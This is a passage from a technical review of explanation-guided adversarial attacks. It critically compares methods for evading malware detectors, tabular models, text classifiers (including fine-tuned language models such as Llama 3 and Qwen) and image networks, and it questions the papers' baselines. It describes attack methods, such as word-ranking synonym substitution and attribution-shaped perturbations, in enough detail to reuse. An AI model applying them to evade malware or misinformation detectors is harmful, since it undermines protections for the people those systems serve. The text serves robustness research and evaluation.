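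The average numbers of changed features aren't directly comparable between attacks, because they leave out failed attempts. In the middle row, a random ranking needed an average of only 3.63 features, fewer than any explanation, but it succeeded on a third as many files, probably the easiest ones. A fair comparison would use only files on which both attacks succeeded.

The count of three or four deliberately changed features out of 2,381 also understates the size of the perturbation. One of the permitted changes shifts the distribution of characters in the file, which in most cases required adding several hundred kilobytes of data. The added data also affects 512 other features that describe the file's bytes. Measured in bytes, the perturbation is thousands of times larger than Demetrio and colleagues'.

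For comparison, Rosenberg and colleagues cite an unguided attack from other work, which learns by trial and error and evaded the same detector less than 25% of the time. That attack transformed whole files, for instance by compressing them, so the two attacks could make different changes. The number of queries is also unknown. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an attacker without access to the target, but their attack stops when the target's label changes, so the attacker must be able to query it. They leave query efficiency to future work.

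They also don't explain how they computed some of the target's feature rankings. They claim that the substitute and target rank features almost identically, and report near-perfect agreement for integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation. Unlike SHAP, these three methods need a network to pass signals back through, and the target consists of decision trees.

Such controls are still hard to find in newer SHAP-guided attacks on malware and network traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite, but did not test, a 2025 attack by Okada and colleagues that uses explanations to evade intrusion detectors in problem space.

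### Making important features expensive

All of these attackers look for important features to change. In 2019, Ballet and colleagues proposed LowProFool, an attack for tabular data. According to *TabAttackBench*, it adapts an earlier minimum-norm attack, DeepFool, and concentrates instead on features of low importance, on the assumption that a person checking the record will look mainly at the important ones. For example, a loan officer would notice a doubled income sooner than a change in some obscure entry.

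It does this by weighting the distance. If vᵢ is the importance of feature i, the weighted L2 length of a perturbation is

√( (v₁δ₁)² + … + (v_dδ_d)² )

so the same change costs nine times as much in a feature with an importance of 0.9 as in one with 0.1.

In a linear model, the cheapest way to lower the score under plain L2 is to change each feature in proportion to its weight wᵢ. Under the weighted length it is to change each one in proportion to wᵢ/vᵢ². If importance equals the size of the weight, this becomes 1/wᵢ for positive weights, and the least important features change most. Take the earlier weights, w = (4, 3, 1, 0.5), ignore feature limits, and let each attack lower the score by exactly 1:

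| Attack | Change to features 1 to 4 | Plain L2 | Weighted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best under plain L2 | −0.15, −0.11, −0.04, −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Best under weighted L2 | −0.06, −0.08, −0.25, −0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Feature 1 only | −0.25, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The first attack needs about a third of the second's plain L2 length, but 40% more weighted length. Only the second fits within a weighted budget of 0.6. Neither attack is better in general, since the comparison depends largely on which distance is used.

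The last row matters most for guided attacks. Under plain L2, changing only the top-ranked feature takes a slightly larger perturbation than the best attack. Under the weighted length, it takes a perturbation twice as large as the best attack, and exactly as large as changing any other single feature, because an important feature's larger weight cancels out its larger effect. An importance ranking then doesn't help in choosing which single feature to change.

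The importance weights in such a distance can be dataset-wide statistics, such as each feature's correlation with the outcome, rather than attributions. Those statistics don't explain individual predictions, so an attack that uses them is unguided in the sense used here.

The choice of measure has also reversed rankings in practice. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) compared five attacks on five datasets, using four measures of how noticeable their changes were. Of the three attacks without a fixed bound, LowProFool did worst overall, behind DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, although it was designed to be hard to notice. LowProFool, FGSM and PGD all tended to make larger changes to features that normally vary little. This is plausibly because features that hardly vary often have little importance, so LowProFool penalizes changes to them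 only lightly, while a measure based on normal variation counts the same changes as conspicuous.

Weighting the distance doesn't make a record valid, either. *Tabular Bench* notes that Ballet and colleagues' attack disregards feature types, so it may put a fraction where only a whole number makes sense. A system that checks validity would reject such a record, however small its weighted distance.

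## Text classifiers that are attacked word by word

The natural perturbation budget for text is L0, the number or share of words changed. The altered sentence must also keep its original meaning. The usual attacks rank the words by importance and replace them with synonyms in that order. These attacks are explanation-guided because the importance scores are attributions, though the ranking is seldom called an explanation. The unguided counterpart is either the same attack with the words in random order or a wider search that tries replacements for every word.

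### How TextFooler and PWWS choose words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler. Its attacker sees the model's probabilities but not its weights. The attack has two steps, ranking and replacement:

1. Delete each word in turn and query the model. The word's score is the resulting fall in the correct label's probability. If the deletion changes the label, the rise in the new label's probability is added to the score.
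2. Take the highest-scoring word, leaving out words such as "the". Collect up to 50 near-synonyms, and keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough according to a sentence encoder. Query the model on each. If any of them changes the label, stop and return the one closest to the original text. Otherwise keep the replacement that lowers the correct label's probability most, and go on to the next word.

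The deletion score measures a word's contribution, not the effect of a permitted synonym, and an important word may have no useful one.

Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), which Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, measures both. A word's saliency Sᵢ is the fall in probability when an "unknown" marker takes the word's place. PWWS also tests every synonym of every word before it replaces anything, and records the largest fall, ΔPᵢ. It then replaces words in descending order of

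Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ · ΔPᵢ

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that differ little. A word with a saliency of 0.3 gets only e^0.3 = 1.35 times the weight of a word with a saliency of 0. If the best synonym lowers the probability by 0.05 for the first word and by 0.10 for the second, PWWS replaces the second word first. The order of replacement therefore depends mostly on how much the tested synonyms lower the probability and only a little on the saliency.

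Ren and colleagues' results support this reading. They compared PWWS with two attacks that use the same synonyms but take the words in order of saliency alone or from left to right. Across six classifiers, saliency order reduced accuracy more than left-to-right order on three, less on two and equally on one. PWWS reduced accuracy the most on all six. On a Yahoo! Answers classifier, for example, both simpler orders reduced accuracy to 62.5%, and PWWS reduced it to 53%.

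Jin and colleagues found a much larger benefit from ranking. They attacked BERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned for each task, and replaced TextFooler's word ranking with a random order while keeping the share of changed words the same. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, accuracy after the attack was 11.5% with the ranking and 68.3% without it. The gaps on two other datasets were 68 and 55 percentage points. They don't say whether they matched the share text by text or only on average. If they matched it only on average, the ranked attack could change more words in difficult texts, while the random attack could not.

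### Meaning constraints as a budget

The similarity thresholds in step 2 limit the perturbation, as ε does for images. Loosening them gives the attacker more synonyms and makes every attack stronger, but they have no agreed unit.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked the adversarial examples that TextFooler's thresholds accept. In one MR review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's label changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the new text. On average, human judges were unsure whether TextFooler had preserved the meaning (3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5). Jin and colleagues' judges had given a much better score, 0.91 out of 1, but they were asked whether the texts were similar rather than whether the meaning was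 preserved. Morris and colleagues argue that two sentences can look similar but mean different things.

They then raised the thresholds until people generally agreed that the meaning was intact, and added a grammar checker. On five datasets, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

The stricter thresholds also allowed a fair comparison with an older attack, which uses a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate altered texts. Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler beat it by 95.8% to 70.0% on SNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. But the two attacks had used different constraints. Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR under the same ones:

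| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% success, 77 queries | 95.0% success, 3,226 queries |
| Stricter | 10.6% success, 27 queries | 12.0% success, 4,432 queries |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often under both sets of constraints, but it used more than 40 times as many queries. Changing the constraints shifted the success rate by about 80 points, compared with 1 to 4 points for changing the search. The success rate of a new attack with its own thresholds is therefore very weak evidence of how well it ranks words.

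Strict constraints also make search methods hard to compare, because they leave few replacements to search through. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, found that optimisation methods gave no improvement in a constrained setting. Simple heuristics that picked near neighbours without querying the target achieved substantial success with about a tenth of the queries. They concluded that the standard benchmark tasks were too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research. However, *BufferSearch* (2023) reports that this kind of sampling fails on long film reviews.

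### Search methods under the same constraints

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, ran the most useful comparison of ranked and unranked attacks. They used three sources of synonyms, each with its own similarity and part-of-speech constraints, and changed only the search within each setting. They attacked BERT and an LSTM (an older recurrent network) on MR and Yelp (a set of longer business reviews), and BERT alone on SNLI, for a total of 15 settings. No search could change the same word twice.

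A text of W words with T replacements for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, far too many to test. The searches deal with this in different ways:

- Ranked attacks score the words once and then replace them in that order, which takes on the order of W·T queries. The rankings were deletion, an "unknown" marker, PWWS and the size of the gradient, with a random order as the control.
- Greedy search tests every replacement for every word, keeps the best one and repeats, which takes up to about W²·T queries.
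- Beam search does the same but keeps the best 4 or 8 texts after each round instead of one.
- The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation each improve a population of 60 altered texts over at most 20 rounds.

These results are for BERT, with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and no limit on queries. The query counts cover only successful attacks, and the shares of words changed cover only texts on which every method succeeded.

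| Search | Yelp success | Yelp queries | Yelp words changed | MR success | MR queries | MR words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% | 53.4% | 24 | 17.3% |
| Gradient ranking | 53.7% | 94 | 9.1% | 53.4% | 24 | 14.6% |
| Deletion ranking | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% | 54.0% | 40 | 14.6% |
| PWWS | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% | 58.2% | 71 | 10.8% |
| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% | 59.4% | 69 | 10.3% |
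| Beam, 8 texts | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% | 65.8% | 303 | 10.1% |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% | 65.6% | 1,063 | 12.3% |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% | 65.4% | 2,078 | 16.1% |

With unlimited queries, the wider searches have the highest success rates, and greedy and beam search also change the fewest words. On MR, greedy search succeeds more often than PWWS while using fewer queries and changing fewer words. On SNLI, where texts are short, it succeeds more often than deletion ranking and uses fewer queries for two of the three synonym sources. With WordNet, greedy search reached 49.6% success with 19 queries, while deletion ranking reached 46.7% with 30.

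Ranking outperforms other search methods on long texts when queries are limited. On Yelp, the deletion attack reached 86% of greedy search's success rate with a sixth of the queries. On both review datasets, ranked attacks did better at small query budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook them as the budget grew. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam search or particle swarm otherwise.

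Comparing deletion with a random order measures how much the ranking contributes. Averaged over the five combinations of model and dataset, deletion beat random order by 0.5 points with WordNet, 1.4 points with synonyms from word embeddings, and 9.1 points with HowNet, another lexical database. For BERT on Yelp, the HowNet gap was 19.6 points. The HowNet gap probably comes from the limit on overall similarity, because a random order uses up the allowed change on unimportant words and leaves less for the important ones.

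These gaps are much smaller than those Jin and colleagues found, probably because their random attack had to stop after a set number of words. Yoo and colleagues let theirs continue as long as the constraints allowed. A ranking therefore helps more under a tight limit on words than under a similarity threshold alone, as the L0 results for images suggest.

In Yoo and colleagues' tests, ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with the "unknown" marker worked at least as well as ranking them by gradient in 12 of 15 settings. On SNLI with HowNet, the gradient ranking reached only 68.4%, compared with 82.6% for a random order. Jin and colleagues thought that an attacker with white-box access could easily find the important words from the gradient. But Yoo and colleagues' gradient score uses only the gradient's size, so a word can rank highly even if every available synonym would raise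 the correct label's score. Gradients can also mispredict the effect of large changes, as they did for pixels.

### Counting the queries spent on a ranking

Deletion ranking uses 40 queries on a 40-word sentence before the attacker replaces any words. Whether the ranking is worth those queries depends on the query budget and on how many candidate replacements each word has.

Suppose each word has 10 permitted replacements, so trying one word takes 10 queries. Eight of the 40 words are useful, and the attack succeeds once it replaces two of them. Suppose also that the deletion ranking puts all eight useful words at the top.

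| Attack | Queries needed | Success with 50 queries | Success with 500 queries | Words changed on success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 91 on average | 26% | 100% | about 9 on average |
| Deletion ranking | 40 + 20 = 60 | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| Greedy search | 400 + 390 = 790 | 0% | 0% | 2 |

(The average of about nine words is for random order with enough queries to finish.)

With a budget of 50 queries, the ranked attack has 10 left after ranking, which is enough to try one word. The random attack can try five words, and the chance that at least two of them are useful is 26%. With 500 queries, both succeed, but the ranked attack changes two words and the random one about nine. If the meaning constraints allowed only five changes, the random attack's chance of success would stay at 26% however many queries it had. Greedy search uses 400 of the 500 queries on its first round and can't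 finish a second.

Which attack wins depends on the assumptions. If changing one useful word were enough, then with 50 queries the ranked attack would always succeed and the random one would succeed 69% of the time. If stricter constraints left only three replacements per word, the ranked attack would need 46 queries and greedy search 237. The ranked attack would then succeed at both budgets, and greedy search would succeed at 500 without a ranking. This is probably one reason greedy search did so well on SNLI, where the texts were short and the constraints strict.

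The real experiments show the same shift. Under TextFooler's loose constraints, an attack on BERT took 1,134 queries on IMDB, whose film reviews average 215 words, so ranking the words took about a fifth of the queries. Under Yoo and colleagues' stricter constraints, the deletion attack on MR with WordNet took 40 queries and the random one took 24, so ranking took roughly 40% of the deletion attack's queries. At the smallest budgets, their random and gradient orders beat the deletion ranking because they used no queries on ranking.

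### Explain2Attack

An attacker can rank words without querying the target by learning from other data which words matter. In *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020), the attacker trains two networks together on a similar dataset, such as business reviews when the target classifies film reviews. A selector picks a few words from each text, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. After training, the attacker discards the classifier and uses the selector's scores to rank the words of the text under attack. The replacement step is almost the same as TextFooler's.

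Compared with TextFooler, accuracy after the attack differed by less than 0.6 points in all eight tests. These are five of them, with query counts rounded:

| Target and data | Words per text | Queries, TextFooler | Queries, Explain2Attack | Words changed, TextFooler | Words changed, Explain2Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 215 | 981 | 874 | 18.7 | 22.0 |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 215 | 444 | 405 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
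| LSTM, IMDB | 215 | 500 | 441 | 7.6 | 11.3 |
| Convolutional network, Amazon reviews | 100 | 379 | 349 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| BERT, MR | 20 | 182 | 184 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

On IMDB, skipping the word ranking should save Explain2Attack roughly 215 queries, but the totals fell by only 40 to 107. The attack apparently used the rest to replace more words. In all eight tests, it changed more words than TextFooler, by 14% to 57%. Explain2Attack therefore uses fewer queries but makes a larger perturbation, so which attack is better depends on which budget is tighter.

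Hossam and colleagues also measure efficiency as queries per changed word, which makes an attack look more efficient when it changes more words. For BERT on IMDB, the figure fell from 52.5 to 39.7, but it would have fallen only to 46.7 if the attack had changed 18.7 words, as TextFooler did.

They also tried several training datasets and reported the best one for each target, which gave their method some tuning that TextFooler didn't get. More importantly, they didn't test attacking words in random order, which also needs no queries for ranking. In Yoo and colleagues' experiment on Yelp with BERT and WordNet, switching from deletion-based ranking to random order halved the queries, lowered success by 0.4 points and raised the share of changed words from 9.4% to 11.2%. Yoo and colleagues used stricter constraints, so the saving would be smaller under Hossam and colleagues' settings. Still,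 no one can credit the saved queries to the explanation until the learned ranking outperforms a random one.

A follow-up, *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021), trains the selector on the target model's own outputs and reports higher success with fewer queries on most datasets. Collecting those outputs also takes queries, which a fair count would spread over all the texts attacked. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) keeps a ranking but computes it with fewer queries by combining attention scores with a hashing method.

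### Cheaper rankings on language models

Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, find important words by deleting whole segments of text. In the simplest version, taken from earlier work, the attacker deletes each half of the text in turn, keeps the half whose removal weakens the prediction more, and repeats until one word is left. For a 40-word text, this takes at most 12 queries instead of 40. In the worked example above, where the full ranking failed, an attacker with 50 queries could succeed by finding and replacing two useful words with 44 queries.

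The halving search can miss words that matter only in context, so Belde and colleagues split the text into sentences first, divide any that are still too long, and delete single words only within the most important segment. They tested this on classifiers that included the language models GPT-2, GPT-Neo, T5 and Llama 3. The table compares ordinary deletion ranking with the sentence-based version that splits long segments into three, on IMDB:

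| Target | Success, deletion | Success, sentence-based | Queries, deletion | Queries, sentence-based | Words changed, deletion | Words changed, sentence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 98% | 425 | 362 | 7% | 9% |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 71% | 303 | 302 | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 593 | 443 | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-Neo | 98% | 98% | 462 | 445 | 8% | 11% |
| T5 | 99% | 98% | 412 | 368 | 8% | 11% |
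| Llama 3 | 98% | 97% | 430 | 454 | 7% | 10% |

The new method used about 10% fewer queries on average across the six models, but more on Llama 3. Belde and colleagues illustrate their saving of up to 25.82% with a drop from 484 to 362 queries on DistilBERT, but the halving search was the method that used 484. Deletion ranking needed 425, so the saving against it is 15%. As with Explain2Attack, the ranking that needed fewer queries usually changed more words, and these results include no random-order baseline. They do show that small word changes still fool fine-tuned language models very often when the constraints are loose. Here the attack could change any number of words, and its basic version used WordNet synonyms without the similarity thresholds that Morris and colleagues had applied.

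When a service returns only a label, deleting a word usually reveals nothing, because the label stays the same. *LimeAttack* (2023) avoids this problem by fitting LIME to the labels of altered texts. With 100 queries per text, it reports higher success and fewer changed words than earlier label-only attacks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) combines a LIME ranking with beam search, on the grounds that replacing words strictly in order of importance can change some needlessly.

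More recent label-only work treats queries as a fixed budget from the start. *LBA* (2026) defines the task as finding the most fluent and similar adversarial text within a set number of queries. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also reserves a fixed share of the budget for the explanation. It looks for a "pivot set", a small group of words that nearly always preserves the label when other words are masked at random. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone isn't enough to preserve the label this reliably, but keeping both "great" and "character" is. The attack then replaces the words in the pivot set with synonyms, and moves on to others if queries remain.

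Liang and colleagues compared PivotAttack with seven other label-only attacks, including LimeAttack, at 100 queries per text. The targets included the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which classified texts from instructions alone, and a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers report that PivotAttack had the highest success rate and the best query efficiency, including on the fine-tuned model. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

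PivotAttack chooses words that are enough to preserve a label, but replacing those words doesn't always change it. If a review calls a film both "great" and "wonderful", either word alone might keep the label positive, in which case replacing only one wouldn't change it. PivotAttack's limit on changed words also depends on how many queries remain. According to the published formula, the limit can tighten only once fewer queries remain than the text has words. Comparing its success at 50 and 500 queries may therefore change the perturbation budget as well as the query budget.

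## Explanations taken from a substitute model

An attacker who can't see the target's weights can compute explanations on a substitute model instead, as Rosenberg and colleagues did in their malware attack. For a fair comparison, the unguided attack needs the same substitute and the same data to run through it. In image attacks, the substitute's explanations can either speed up a search that queries the target or help build an adversarial example that the attacker submits without any search.

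### Why searching fewer dimensions takes fewer queries

An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient by trial and error. They add small random vectors u₁, …, u_N to the input, measure how the score changes along each one, and average the vectors, weighted by those changes:

ĝ = (1/N) · Σ (g · uᵢ) uᵢ

Here g is the true gradient, and g · uᵢ is the measured change. The estimate ĝ is right on average, but each of the d dimensions adds random error. For Gaussian vectors, the squared cosine of the angle between ĝ and g is roughly N/(N + d + 1). If the cosine is 0.1, a step along ĝ lowers the score a tenth as much as a step of the same L2 length along g.

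Suppose the attacker draws the random vectors only from a subspace with r dimensions, which contains a share s of the gradient's squared length. The squared cosine is then about s · N/(N + r + 1). A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which gives these cosines:

| Search space | 100 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 dimensions | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 dimensions containing half the gradient's squared length | 0.21 | 0.67 |
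| 1,000 random dimensions | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Random dimensions don't help, because 1,000 of them contain less than 1% of the gradient's squared length on average. The subspace has to contain more than a random one of the same size would. But with s = 0.5, a search confined to the subspace can't raise the cosine above 0.71 however many queries the attacker makes, and a search of all dimensions would overtake it after about 150,000 queries.

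HSJA, which uses only labels, also needs more queries when there are more dimensions, because it takes random steps at the boundary between two labels and records which ones cross it.

### A subspace learned from another model's gradients

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, use a substitute to find a good subspace:

1. Compute the gradients of a public network, DenseNet-121, on 9,000 auxiliary images.
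2. Explain the network's output on each image with integrated gradients, SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM (which makes a heat map of important regions from a late layer of the network). Multiply the gradient by this map, so that important pixels keep most of their gradient and unimportant ones lose it.
3. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds it from that code, to reproduce both the plain and the multiplied gradients.
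4. During the attack, draw random codes, expand them to full size with the second half of the autoencoder, and use the results in place of an existing attack's random vectors.

The explanation shapes the search space before the search begins. Because it concerns another model's decisions about other images, it guides the attack more loosely than a SHAP map of the image under attack would.

Liu and colleagues argue that a small subspace should be enough, because the gradient of any loss is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, and there are far fewer classes than pixels. This holds for a single image, but the class gradients differ between images, so one small subspace may not suit them all. Experiments are needed to show whether a subspace learned on DenseNet-121 works against another network.

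Liu and colleagues tested the method on several attacks, including HSJA, using the same settings for the guided and unguided versions. The table gives the median L2 distance that HSJA needed and the share of images that would still be classified correctly at an L2 budget of 2. The EfficientNet and ResNet-34 rows cover 100 images each. For the vision transformer, they sampled an additional 1,000 images.

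| Target | Unguided | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, ImageNet | 2.05 (51%) | 1.40 (31%) | 1.30 (26%) | 1.49 (27%) | 1.39 (32%) |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 1.63 (39%) | 1.07 (20%) | 1.12 (21%) | 1.07 (20%) | 1.07 (20%) |
| ResNet-34, cars | 2.94 (73%) | 2.51 (59%) | 2.42 (58%) | 2.48 (59%) | 2.40 (59%) |

The guided versions needed smaller perturbations in every case. The largest gain came on a network that identifies bird species, where Grad-CAM reduced the median distance from 2.64 to 0.82. On the same dataset, unguided HSJA took about 10,000 queries to lower accuracy to 66% at the budget of 2, while the guided attack took fewer than 1,000.

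The four explanation methods did about equally well. On EfficientNet, the gap between 26% and 32% is six images, which is too few to show that integrated gradients are better than SHAP.

### What the unguided opponents lacked

The unguided attacks had no reference model or auxiliary images, so the table measures the combined effect of the substitute, the data, the autoencoder and the explanations.

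Liu and colleagues ran an ablation that separates the effect of the explanations from that of the autoencoder. They gave the same images and gradients to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear method for finding a small subspace, and it did about as well as the unguided attack. An autoencoder trained on plain gradients, which is the right control for the explanations, did better. Adding the explanations improved the results again, in both distance and queries. The paper shows these results as curves, without a table of distances, so the size of the gain is harder to judge than its direction.

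Other results suggest that the explanations contribute less than the reference model and the auxiliary data. In attacks on the vision transformer, switching between LIME and SHAP changed the median distance by at most 0.03, while the median ranged from 1.24 to 1.43 across reference models. Guided attacks on the vision transformer needed distances of 1.31 to 1.35 with auxiliary photographs from Caltech-101, a smaller collection of everyday objects, compared with 1.07 to 1.12 with ImageNet photographs. The unguided distance was 1.63 in both experiments.

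Even unrelated data helped, though. Against a bird classifier trained from scratch, unguided HSJA needed a median distance of 1.81. The guided attack needed about 0.6 with auxiliary images from ImageNet and about 0.76 with photographs of celebrities' faces. An explanation of how DenseNet-121 responds to a face can't reveal much about how another network recognises a bird, so the autoencoder probably learned something more general, such as the tendency of useful perturbations to vary smoothly between neighbouring pixels. Its design would encourage smoothness anyway, because it builds each full-size vector by enlarging a small grid four times.

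The attacker could test this idea by filling small grids with random numbers, enlarging them to the size of the image by interpolation, and giving them to HSJA as a control. This needs no reference model, data or explanation. If it worked nearly as well, the gain would come from smoothness.

How much guidance appears to help depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Liu and colleagues also guided Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients from the target's scores. On the bird dataset, guidance reduced its median distance about fourfold, from 11.18 to about 2.7. Unguided HSJA had reached 2.64 using only labels, and an attacker who receives scores could run it instead, so guided Bandits only roughly matched an unguided attack that needs less information. On ImageNet, guided Bandits did worse than HSJA, with a median of about 4.0 against 1.63 and 2.05.

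An unguided attacker with a substitute model could also run PGD on it and submit the result to the target. *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) compared attacks that combine several substitutes with queries to the target against baselines that don't query it, and found that refining the examples with queries offered little or no benefit. Evaluations should therefore compare any attack that uses both a substitute and queries with one that uses the substitute alone.

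### Transfer attacks and step sizes from heat maps

The main risk in a transfer attack is overfitting to the substitute, because an example that exploits one network's peculiarities may fail on every other network. In a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, repeated FGSM steps on a ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images, but only 36.5% of the same examples fooled a VGG-16. MI-FGSM, the momentum attack that EG-Booster used as a baseline under the name MIM, raised the VGG-16 rate to 57.9%. VMI-FGSM, which also uses gradients from nearby points to steady its direction, raised it to 70.8%. All three attacks had an L∞ bound of 16/255 and, like most transfer attacks, used no attributions.

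Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhance Stealthiness and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, add class activation maps to VMI-FGSM. These heat maps show which regions of an image support a class. The attack takes the direction of each step from the gradient of a ResNet-50 and the size of each pixel's step from maps made on three other networks:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (λ · α) · (w · M) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

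M is the highest value among the three maps at each pixel, α is the basic step size, and λ and w are constants. Like the SHAP attack, this method changes important pixels more than others.

With an L∞ bound of 16/255, this attack fooled 13 ImageNet networks on an average of 66.5% of images after ten steps, compared with 54.8% for VMI-FGSM. The 13 targets include the ResNet-50 and the three networks that supplied the maps, but this overlap doesn't explain the lead, because the averages on the other nine targets are 63.0% and 50.4%.

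The step size might explain the difference in results. VMI-FGSM moved each pixel by at most 1/500 per step, or 0.02 after ten steps, less than a third of the permitted 0.063. The guided attack multiplied its steps by λ · w = 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and then by the map. If the maps run from 0 to 1, it could move the most important pixels by 0.03. Both attacks had the same bound and neither reached it, but the guided attack could get closer to it in the same number of steps.

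A pixel needs 32 steps to reach the bound at 1/500 per step, and 21 steps at 1.5 times that speed. Xia and colleagues report that their attack levelled off at around the 20th step, about ten steps before its competitors. A larger step would achieve roughly the same result without any map. The comparison lacks a control that runs VMI-FGSM with a step of 1.5/500.

One experiment replaced the explanation map with random weights, but its results are hard to use. The attack with random weights had a success rate of 0% on six of the 13 networks, including one where equal steps for all pixels reached 58%. These zeros seem more likely to come from failed runs than from weak attacks.

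Xia and colleagues' comparison at equal success rates is better evidence. When both attacks averaged 71%, the guided one made smaller changes. The paper lists L2 values of 158.56 for the guided attack and 182.64 for the unguided one, but these match the sums of squared changes implied by its mean squared errors. The actual L2 distances would be the square roots, about 12.6 and 13.5, which differ by 7%. (The listed L∞ values are about 0.28 for every attack, far above the bound, so the pixels may have been on another scale.) The guided attack also used three more networks than VMI-FGSM. A fair baseline would average the gradients of all four.

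### Attributions of features inside the network

The feature importance-aware attack (FIA), which Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) introduced, scores features inside the substitute instead of pixels. An intermediate layer of a network turns the image into many activations, F₁, F₂ and so on, each of which responds to some pattern. FIA works in two steps:

1. Hide random parts of the image many times and compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each activation. The average gradient, Δₖ, is the importance of feature k.
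2. Change the image within the L∞ bound so that Σ Δₖ · Fₖ(x′) becomes as small as possible.

Suppose two features have importances of 2 and −1 and activations of 3 and 1, so their weighted sum is 5. If the attack lowers the first activation to 1 and raises the second to 4, the sum falls to −2. The attack has weakened a feature that supported the correct class and strengthened one that counted against it. Averaging gradients over many partly hidden images should cancel those peculiar to the substitute and leave those tied to the object's features, which other networks probably use too.

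The neuron attribution-based attack (NAA) keeps this plan but computes the importances with a method similar to integrated gradients. It follows a path from a baseline image to the input and measures how much each neuron contributes to the change in output, whereas FIA measures an averaged sensitivity.

Wang, Guo and colleagues reported that FIA improved on the best existing transfer attacks by 9.5% against ordinary networks and 12.8% against defended ones.

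### The gains under equal settings

In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the field lacked a systematic evaluation of transfer attacks and identified problems in the existing evaluations. They tested 23 attacks, including FIA and NAA, against 11 defences, including the commercial service Google Cloud Vision.

In the newer benchmark, from 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran each attack on 1,000 images, using a ResNet-50 as the substitute, an L∞ bound of 16/255 and ten steps. Their published averages include the ResNet-50, which nearly every attack fools. The averages below exclude it and cover the other 12 targets: seven ordinary networks and five defences.

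| Attack | Attribution it uses | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated FGSM | None | 22% |
| MI-FGSM | None | 33% |
| FIA | Internal features | 36% |
| NAA | Internal features | 37% |
| SIM | None | 44% |
| MIG | Integrated gradients | 44% |
| DIM | None | 46% |
| VMI-FGSM | None | 49% |
| RPA | Internal features | 57% |
| BFA | Internal features | 69% |
| MEF | None | 76% |
| OPS | None | 90% |

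FIA still beats MI-FGSM, the attack the benchmark builds it on, but by only 5.1 points on the seven ordinary networks and 0.2 points on the five defences. DIM, a 2019 method that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, beats both FIA and NAA. Wang, Ge and colleagues also find that several later methods fail to outperform earlier ones among other kinds of transfer attack, and they suggest that some previous studies may not have compared attacks fairly.

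The benchmark may underrate NAA, which fooled its own substitute on only 84.7% of images, compared with 99.9% for MI-FGSM, perhaps because NAA's settings didn't suit a ResNet-50. The success rates also seem to include images that a target misclassifies without any attack. One adversarially trained target has an error rate of about 40% under all the weaker attacks. Most of these errors would probably occur without an attack, which would obscure differences between those attacks. The benchmark also doesn't combine attacks from different categories, so adding FIA's objective to DIM might still improve DIM.

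RPA provides the strongest evidence here for using attributions. It uses FIA's objective but hides whole patches of various sizes when it computes the importances. This raised the average from 36% to 57%, so the way an attacker computes importances can matter a great deal. The result doesn't show whether the attack needs real importances at all, which could be determined by testing random weights in the same objective.

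The strongest attacks in the table use no attributions, but the benchmark fixes only the perturbation bound and the number of steps, not the number of gradients each attack computes. MI-FGSM computes one gradient in each of its ten steps. VMI-FGSM also computes gradients at several nearby points in each step, and OPS computes them for many randomly altered versions of the image and the model.

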